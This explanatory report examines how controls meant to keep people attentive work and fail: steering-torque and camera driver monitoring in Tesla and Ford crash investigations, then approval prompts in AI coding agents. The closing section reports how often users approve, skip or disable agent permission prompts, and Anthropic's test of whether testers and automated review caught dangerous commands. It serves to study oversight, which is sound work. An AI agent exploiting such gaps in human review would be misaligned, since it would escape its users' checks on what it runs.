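NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles attending earlier accidents. Its *ODI Resume* (2022), from the Office of Defects Investigation, reviews 16 collisions with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. The scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact in the crashes with video. Investigators had more detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet all 11 cars had registered hands on the wheel, and only two of the drivers had received a reminder in the preceding five minutes. The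 agency concluded that drivers "may be compliant with the driver engagement strategy as designed".

This is the strongest evidence that minimal compliance can have serious consequences. However, the car logs only the proxy signal, so the entry looks the same whether the driver was holding the wheel and daydreaming or had defeated the sensor. In both cases, the control accepted a signal from a driver who was not responding to a visible hazard.

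NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed investigation EA22002, the agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

That left 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the collision. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and the remaining 111 left it after the driver inadvertently switched Autosteer off. Across the investigation, the agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

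NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before 109 of the frontal collisions. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In eight it was visible for less than two seconds, so an attentive driver might have softened the impact but perhaps not prevented it. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before the crash. These drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" the requirements of Tesla's monitoring at the time.

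"Misuse" may seem an odd word when the drivers satisfied the control. NHTSA took the position in 2022 that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly if the maker could have foreseen the misuse from the design. On that view, a carmaker cannot answer a pattern of crashes by inattentive drivers merely by pointing out that its manual tells them to watch the road.

The car required drivers to turn the wheel slightly, but a stronger turn cancelled Autosteer while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined in detail 55 of the 111 crashes that followed an inadvertent switch-off. In 43 of the 55, the driver's steering had cancelled Autosteer less than five seconds before the crash. NHTSA blamed inattention combined with the system's design, but did not report how many of the drivers had been responding to a reminder.

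None of these numbers is a crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Crash investigations also leave out the times when an attentive driver braked and avoided a crash. The records therefore show that the hand sensor let inattentive drivers keep using Autopilot, but not how often it did so, or whether driving with Autopilot was more dangerous overall than driving without it.

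### The recall and the inquiry into its effect

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy. The text of the alerts became larger and, on two models, moved higher on the screen. Monitoring became stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and also near traffic controls away from highways. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if it shut off three or five times because they ignored alerts. The limit depended on whether a cabin camera was available. To address inadvertent steering, drivers could choose a setting in which cancelling Autosteer also cancelled the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.

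By the end of 2025, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive, which NHTSA had doubts about from early on.

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2024), cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, and the 20 included all three of the earlier crash types. In preliminary tests with the camera's view obscured, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

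Although the recall was meant to fix insufficient controls, it also left the new steering setting off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

The twenty crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every such crash, but nobody can tell whether crashes became less frequent without knowing how far the remedied cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that would help, including weekly mileage and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings in cars with and without the remedy, and the dates of every suspension. Tesla first responded on July 1, 2024. It requested confidential treatment for the entire response, so no public version exists (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential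 Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024). NHTSA appeared not to have closed the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

### Gaming the control or learning from it

One reading of this evidence is that drivers do not want to supervise, so they find the easiest way to satisfy or defeat whatever check the carmaker installs. A better sensor would then only lead them to look for another trick. The other reading is that drivers learn from the control what counts as paying attention. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, takes this view. He said that if drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that. If he is right, a better control would improve drivers' habits.

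The market for defeat devices supports the first reading, as does the driver who was locked out 12 times in a month. Some people in the Tesla study also knew the timing of the alerts well enough to keep doing something else, pausing only to stop each alert.

But the learning account explains more of what the 14 drivers did. In the first week, four out of five alerts went to people who already had a hand on the wheel. Holding the wheel did not reliably prevent alerts, but nudging it reliably ended them, so a driver with no wish to cheat could conclude that nudging mattered and holding was optional. The same drivers also learned to avoid the real penalties, the slowdown and lockout. Whether they learned good or bad habits depended on what each part of the system rewarded.

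Both readings can also be true of the same driver at different times, since a driver may learn the interval innocently and exploit it later. To separate them, a study would have to change the control while keeping the same drivers. The Volvo study came close with its updated reminders, but its recruitment also changed, which made the comparison unreliable.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation in Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. The Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering adjustment within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. A Tesla driver must then switch the function back on, but the General Motors system can resume by itself once the driver has recentered the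 car and stopped steering.

Respondents watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own brand. In one, the road was clear. In another, they came up behind a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line, and in a third the pickup was weaving. On the clear road, owners of systems with and without shared steering gave similar answers about whether they would have their hands on the wheel. Owners of shared-steering systems were 40 percent less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-off while passing the steady pickup, and 48 percent less likely with the weaving one. They were also 26 to 36 percent more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

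Most respondents believed that their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. But the behavior they reported differed according to whether the system actually stayed on. This suggests that they had picked up a habit from using the car without correctly understanding how the system worked, much as the learning account would predict. Mueller's explanation is that drivers become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time.

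The survey measured stated intentions, and its respondents had chosen their cars, so more cautious people may have bought particular brands. Different rules about keeping hands on the wheel are a less likely explanation, because each steering design included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving in some conditions. NHTSA reached a compatible conclusion from its own vehicle tests. It found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, whereas the other systems it tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed on their own.

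Shared steering also differs from a reminder because it requires no extra proof of attention. It removes a burden that the car had placed on drivers who intervened. It is useful even if some drivers do trick the controls, because steering around a drifting trailer is already part of supervising the car.

Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier and escalating them faster, and adjusting both to a driver's record of ignored alerts. They have not tested this. Earlier reminders would leave drivers less time to look away, but a torque sensor would probably also trigger more false alarms for drivers whose hands are resting on the wheel. Each false alarm would draw the driver's eyes to the screen, so the timing would be hard to improve without also replacing the sensor.

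## Controls that watch the driver with a camera

A camera pointed at the driver tracks attention more closely than a steering-wheel torque sensor, because it can detect when a driver who is holding the wheel is looking at the footwell. Cars that permit hands-free driving depend on these cameras. But a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it, and in two fatal crashes in 2024 the monitoring classified drivers as attentive in the seconds before they hit stationary cars.

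### From a face to an alert

Both crashes involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, describes how the control works. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and the car checks only their gaze. On other roads, it also checks for force on the steering wheel and displays a first warning after 15 seconds without any.

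A small camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software uses the position of the head and eyes to estimate which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windshield, a side window, the instrument panel, the central screen or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windshield.

A glance-time rule then determines when these readings trigger an alert. In the Mach-E, the first alert comes after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there and a chime follows three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. If the driver ignores them, a continuous sound and a vibration follow, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds, the shortest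 time the UN regulation permits, normally resets the timer.

At 70 mph a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds, but a shorter limit would produce more alerts for drivers checking a junction or reading directions.

Some systems also monitor the driver's eyelids. According to *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* (Morris, 2023), Tesla introduced a drowsiness warning that relies on signs such as yawns and blinks. Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera to detect drowsiness or intoxication. A separate feature inferred drowsiness from the driver's steering, so it could not work while BlueCruise was steering.

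A camera can record that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about it or is ready to brake. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers may notice a hazard ahead and still leave it to the automation.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the center lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. Moments earlier, a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

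The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station, which would have appeared on the central screen. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The monitoring system therefore recorded the driver looking away from the road for four of the five seconds, but it still classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert during that time.

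The system was following its rule, since no look away lasted five seconds and each brief look at the road reset the timer. Every glance at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car displays. Together, the glances were dangerous because no look at the road was long enough for the driver to recognize a stationary car.

The car gave the driver two attention reminders, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each came after he had looked away for either five or eight seconds, but the log does not show which. The NTSB estimates from this that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although the first glance must have begun more than 30 seconds before the crash. The driver later told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road and did not recall any alerts.

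The camera also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact. The driver's left eye appears closed and the right eye partly open, but a blink and drowsiness can look the same in a single frame. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction, probably by the navigation display, and to overreliance on the automation.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. Both drivers died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered.

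This driver received a reminder 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later the system recorded her eyes back on the road. For the last five seconds before the crash, it recorded an unbroken gaze at the windshield and classified her, with high confidence, as attentive. But the saved photograph shows her holding a dark object, which the NTSB concluded was probably a phone.

Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and found that the system could classify looking at a phone as looking at the road. The camera films the driver's face, so it does not show what lies between the driver's eyes and the windshield. The system therefore probably measured the driver's gaze incorrectly in Philadelphia, and a stricter time limit would not have corrected that error. The camera measured gaze well enough in the San Antonio crash, but the rule did not account for the pattern.

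The reminder in Philadelphia worked as Ford intended, since the system registered a gaze at the windshield within three seconds. But the car was then still almost half a mile from the stopped vehicles, and the rule did not require the driver to keep watching for hazards after the alert ended.

### Alcohol, speed and the limits of the car

Alcohol played a different role in each crash. In Philadelphia, the NTSB named the Ford driver's impairment as a cause, together with distraction and overreliance on the automation. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured her alcohol level at 0.126 grams per deciliter. A later test of a separate blood sample found 0.078, along with the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08 within two hours of driving.

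In San Antonio, police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver. The Honda's driver had been drinking and had a blood alcohol level of 0.326, about four times the Texas legal limit. That may explain why the Honda was stopped in a traffic lane, but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it.

Speed was the most important factor in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB concluded that if the car had been traveling at 45 mph, its collision warning and automatic emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or lessen the impact. Ford offered a cruise control that adapts to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with that feature on, a driver could have set the car to travel at 65 mph through that work zone.

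The cars were also poor at detecting stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because signs and bridges can resemble stopped cars, and sudden braking for them would endanger other traffic. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation. Ford also did not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to identify a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night. In Philadelphia, the sensors identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest level of confidence.

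The driver was therefore the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car, and the system relied mainly on the camera to check that the driver was watching the road. BlueCruise also allows shared steering, but neither driver was using it, and the NTSB notes that shared steering helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order a carmaker or regulator to act. It made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles:

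- The monitoring should warn about short glances that add up over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to keep looks away from the road as short as possible.
- BlueCruise should work only with automatic emergency braking switched on, and its speed control should limit speeding according to traffic, the road and what the system can handle.

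The NTSB also urged NHTSA to require that all new cars with partial automation have similar monitoring, record automation data and automatically notify the maker after a serious crash. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines and repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers, on which NHTSA had already missed a statutory deadline. In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days.

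In Ford's first public response, published by ArcaMax, spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents" and that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. The point about equipment failures does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which concerned the design. The monitoring classified both drivers as attentive while working as Ford intended. The remark about alcohol also obscures that only one of the two Ford drivers showed signs of drinking.

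The trade publication CBT News reported that the board also concluded the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. If so, software updates alone had not solved the problem. NHTSA responded that it had three pending investigations of BlueCruise and would review the recommendations, according to Shepardson.

### Stricter limits in Europe

The European Union has required new car models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The requirement covers ordinary, unaided driving as well as partial automation.

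Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, sets detailed conditions for its top ratings. The NTSB compared those conditions with the monitoring in the two Fords.

| Feature | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP condition for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First alert for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
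| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Detection required, including near the top of the steering wheel |

These conditions address the weaknesses in both crashes, but it is uncertain whether they would have prevented either one. In San Antonio, an alert after three seconds would have interrupted the two long looks away sooner. No look away in the last five seconds before the crash lasted three seconds, so only the count of repeated glances could have triggered another warning. That count would have reset if the driver had looked at the road for two seconds after the second reminder. The published record of individual glances does not cover the first three seconds after that reminder, so it cannot rule out a reset then.

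A warning in the last second or two might also have come too late. In Philadelphia, phone detection could have triggered an alert during the seconds when the Ford's system recorded perfect attention, but the impaired driver would still have had to respond to it.

### Do cameras work better than steering sensors?

The NTSB considers gaze monitoring combined with steering force an improvement on steering force alone, because a camera shows directly where the driver is looking. Its investigation of an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, shows how little steering force may reveal. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, but the sensor detected force from the driver for a total of only 25 seconds, so the car had almost no evidence of what the driver was doing the rest of the time.

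But more information about the driver does not guarantee a better outcome. Consumer Reports began rating partial automation systems in 2023 and IIHS in 2024. IIHS tests how accurately the monitoring tracks the head and eyes, whether it detects an object resembling a phone and whether it resists false signals. These tests assess a car's design, but not how drivers behave after months of use or how often they crash.

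The two organizations also disagreed about some of the same vehicles, but according to the NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other makers' systems. A system can rate better than its competitors and still classify a distracted driver as attentive.

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 regular users by telephone and online in 2021, comparing owners of cars that monitored the driver in different ways. General Motors' Super Cruise permitted hands-free driving and used a camera to check the driver's gaze. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel and relied on a steering sensor. Tesla's Autopilot also required hands on the wheel, and some models had begun to use a camera as well.

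| Share of owners | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text at least sometimes with automation on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| Text at least sometimes with automation off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds with automation on | 54% | 22% | 44% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds with automation off | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Feel comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |

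Super Cruise owners, whose cars monitored gaze most directly, were the most likely to report looking away for more than a few seconds. This does not show that cameras make drivers less attentive, because permission to drive hands-free may encourage other activities and the groups of owners also differed. Super Cruise owners were older on average, and Super Cruise and Tesla owners were more likely than Nissan owners to be men. Still, the results do not support the idea that a camera alone keeps drivers watching the road.

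Reminders also seem to have changed Super Cruise owners' habits least. Among owners who had been doing something other than driving when a reminder came, only 7 percent said they did this less often as a result, and 10 percent said they did it more often. The corresponding figures were 34 and 10 percent for ProPILOT Assist, and 36 and 19 percent for Autopilot. The timing and form of the reminders differed between the systems, so the type of sensor may not explain the gap.

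Current crash reports aren't enough to settle the comparison. No US rule requires cars to record how their partial automation was working before a crash. Makers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they can only report the ones they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. A maker whose cars automatically transmit crash data may therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars don't.

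A fair comparison would give similar drivers the same car and automation, vary only the monitoring, and measure attention without relying on the car's own log.

NTSB head Jennifer Homendy criticized hands-free systems more broadly, saying that they are convenient but do not improve safety because people who use them often pay less attention (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). Her criticism covers the automation and its monitoring together, so it does not show whether a camera makes hands-free driving safer than it would be without one.

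### Videos of sleeping drivers

In 2026 NBC News counted 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted that year. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois cited the count in a September letter to the Secretary of Transportation. Among other questions, he asked how effective NHTSA considers Tesla's cabin camera and what findings would justify a recall (Krishnamoorthi's office, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026). He requested an answer by September 30. Tesla, NHTSA and the department did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

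If even one of these videos is genuine, a Tesla has at least briefly kept moving with its driver asleep. But the videos can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, how many clips are staged or how many miles Teslas covered with the automation on. The 17 videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping drivers, or just more cars on the road and more people filming them. A short clip may also end before the car has gone through all its alerts.

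Individual reports have similar gaps. Carscoops describes a video of a driver nodding off in a Model X, but it is unclear whether Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot was on. In September 2026 a motorist in Colorado reported a Tesla whose two occupants both appeared to be asleep, but police could not find the car (Fedore, 2026, *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*). A Tesla driver told Fedore that the monitoring notices when he dozes off and wakes him, and in such cases a passing motorist usually has nothing to film.

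The owner survey does show what share of Autopilot users reported sleeping while driving, but the answers are hard to believe. Ten percent said they slept at least sometimes with the system on, and 6 percent said they did so with it off, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 6 percent figure suggests that some people misread the question or did not answer seriously.

Drivers told NBC that they had been able to evade the cabin camera, according to Krishnamoorthi's office. Drivers can also buy apps and plug-in devices that unblock video on the car's screen while the car is moving (Electrek, 2026).

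### How carmakers change the strictness

Tesla's monitoring has become stricter in some respects and less demanding in others. The company began using the cabin camera with Autopilot in 2021, added the drowsiness warning in 2023 and tightened several checks in the recall that December. But Full Self-Driving now requires force on the steering wheel only when the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly. This spares attentive drivers many false alarms but makes the system rely more on the camera.

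A 2025 software update drew criticism because it encouraged tired drivers to use the automation. According to Krishnamoorthi's letter, which cites reporting by WIRED, update 2025.32.3 introduced the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). Another message suggested the system to drivers who had drifted in their lane. Krishnamoorthi objected that Full Self-Driving requires constant supervision, which a drowsy driver is less able to provide.

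The message has some merit, because a drowsy driver who is going to continue anyway may be safer for the next few minutes in a car that keeps to its lane. But it could also persuade drivers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped to rest, and supervising is more monotonous than steering. Which effect is larger depends on what drivers do after seeing the message, and Tesla is best placed to find out from its own data.

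Tesla has formally been less flexible about other activities, and its disclaimer still requires active supervision. According to Electrek, watching a screen or working on a laptop from the driver's seat is illegal in every US state, and a more permissive camera would not change that.

Carmakers have a commercial reason to avoid annoying their customers. Ford, for example, sells hands-free BlueCruise by subscription, so it could lose revenue if strict monitoring led people to stop using it. Ford also lets drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise until they next start the car, an option the NTSB criticized. Neither driver in the two crashes had switched off the braking.

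### What owners say about being monitored

Carmakers may overestimate how much their customers object. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, most users of each of the three systems had received an attention reminder, and only about a fifth of those people found it at least somewhat annoying. At least 80 percent of each group considered reminders moderately or extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention.

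Few drivers admitted trying to stop the reminders so they could continue another activity. Among those who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 2 percent of Super Cruise users and 6 percent of users of each of the other systems said they had tried. In total, this was about 17 people, or 3 percent of the whole sample. The true figure is probably higher, because the question asked people to admit to misconduct, and drivers who nudge the wheel out of habit may not think of it as stopping a reminder.

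Lockouts were less popular with those who had experienced them. About four in ten users of Super Cruise and Autopilot said that their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart, although some were describing an ordinary interruption. Just over half of those affected were at least somewhat annoyed. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that most respondents agreed lockouts would make them feel safer once the interviewers had explained their purpose.

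Drivers who had been locked out were somewhat less enthusiastic. Forty-three percent of all Autopilot users said that lockouts were extremely helpful, compared with 32 percent of those who reported having had one. For Super Cruise, the figures were 45 and 39 percent. People may approve of penalizing inattentive drivers in general but resent being penalized themselves. Drivers who get locked out may also be less cautious to begin with, so the lockout didn't necessarily change their minds.

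The survey probably overstates how tolerant owners are. It included only people who regularly used the automation and excluded 256 who never or almost never did, some of whom may have given it up because they disliked the monitoring. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports on another survey, of more than 1,000 drivers, that did not focus on regular users and also found a preference for partial automation with safeguards. But drivers who favor safeguards in a survey may feel differently after repeated false alarms on a long trip.

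## Controls that ask permission: approval prompts in AI agents

An approval prompt does not measure the user's attention, and the key press that answers it is weak evidence that the user read the command. But prompts are easier to study than cameras or steering sensors, because the software can record every answer, and a researcher can replace a routine request with a dangerous one and see who refuses it. In 2026 Anthropic published both kinds of evidence about Claude Code.

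### How prompts build up in a session

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why an online shop charges the wrong sales tax. The agent reads the relevant files without asking. It then proposes a change to one of them, and an approval prompt appears. The programmer compares the old lines with the new ones and allows the change. Next the agent tries to run the shop's tests, install a missing software package, run a short script that checks the tax for fifty addresses, and run the tests again. Each step brings another prompt. If the programmer refuses one, the agent has to find another way or ask what to do. An answer may take only a few seconds, but the programmer can't concentrate on anything else until the agent has finished.

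Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes two short tests of GitHub's agent, Copilot, in Microsoft's code editor. With the default settings, the agent stopped to ask permission nine times in one test and 13 in the other, partly because it asked again each time it checked a word count. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

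OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks less often because it runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated area, and needs permission only to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). At that rate, an agent would still interrupt its user 72 times in a long session of 1,000 actions.

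Reading every prompt may not be enough either. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, prompts show a command rather than what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

### Permitted opt-outs

The narrowest opt-out exempts one type of action. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Claude Code can also save such rules for later sessions. These rules can be much broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets the agent run anything in a particular programming language covers every program the agent might write in that language.

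A wider opt-out turns off prompts for a whole session. Microsoft's VS Code documentation, *Explore Agentic Development*, describes a setting that lets the agent run every tool without asking, though it still stops if it needs the user to make a decision. Some products also let users delegate approvals to automated review.

Programmers have little need to circumvent approval prompts because the products offer so many ways to skip them. A Tesla driver who wanted to silence the steering reminder had to buy a device and break the terms of use, but a programmer only has to change a setting. Employers can stop their staff from running Claude Code with prompts off, and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced the same option for Copilot in June.

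Makers can also steer users away from approving commands themselves. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user who wanted to approve commands personally complained that the approval prompt came with automated review already selected. The number of users who opt out of manual approval therefore depends partly on how the product presents the choice.

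### How often users approve, refuse and opt out

Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code twice, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The August article also reports how many users had opted out of prompts by June.

| What users did | Share | Counted out of | Date in 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 93% | Prompts | March |
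| Approved a permission prompt | 97% | Prompts | August |
| Rejected a plan | 39% | Plans presented for approval | August |
| Started with prompts off | 25% | Interactive sessions | June |
| Had at some time bypassed prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands | 62% | Users | June |
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version | June |

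Between the two articles, the refusal rate fell from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Saved rules should have raised the rate, because they remove routine prompts and leave the unusual ones. Anthropic does not say how many prompts or users each figure is based on, so the two samples may also differ.

Since most commands are harmless, even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex examines every request it receives, and it approved about 99 percent of them in internal use, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Claude Code's users approved a smaller share, although Codex's reviewer receives a different mix of requests.

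The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users do not simply agree to whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the lower rate for commands, 3 percent, as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That is probably true, but plans also give users more to object to. A plan sets out what the agent would build, and a user may reject it just to ask for a change, whereas a command is usually a small step in work the user has already agreed to.

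Developers seem to care more about whether an agent is doing the right work than about whether each step is safe. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65 percent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 percent said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. However, risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings.

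The 62 percent opt-out figure includes people whose only opt-out was telling the agent to stop asking about a harmless command. The share of sessions that start with prompts off, 25 percent, is a better guide to how much work proceeds without approval, although some of those sessions may run in isolated environments, where turning prompts off is reasonable.

The saved rules are more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users have rules that allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules that allow nearly as much. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the control's protection. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that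 a "sizable minority" of internal users had a similarly broad rule.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information, and some reports involved both problems. The reports cannot show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because nobody knows how many sessions without prompts caused no damage.

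### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a dangerous prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

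Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Claude Code's form of automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

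The testers caught only 5 percent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. The testers and auto mode therefore tended to miss the same commands, and adding these testers as a second check would have stopped only six more.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

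That decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say what determined the timing of the swap. If it came after a fixed time, for instance, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command at any point. Randomizing how many harmless prompts each tester sees first could separate fatigue from haste. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about 83 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session still approved it.

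### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic published these results in the same article that made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic gains from fewer prompts. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes, and it promotes the feature as a way to leave its newest models running for hours. The article does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands suited auto mode's strengths. But Anthropic has also acknowledged auto mode's limits. In March it wrote that the feature was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

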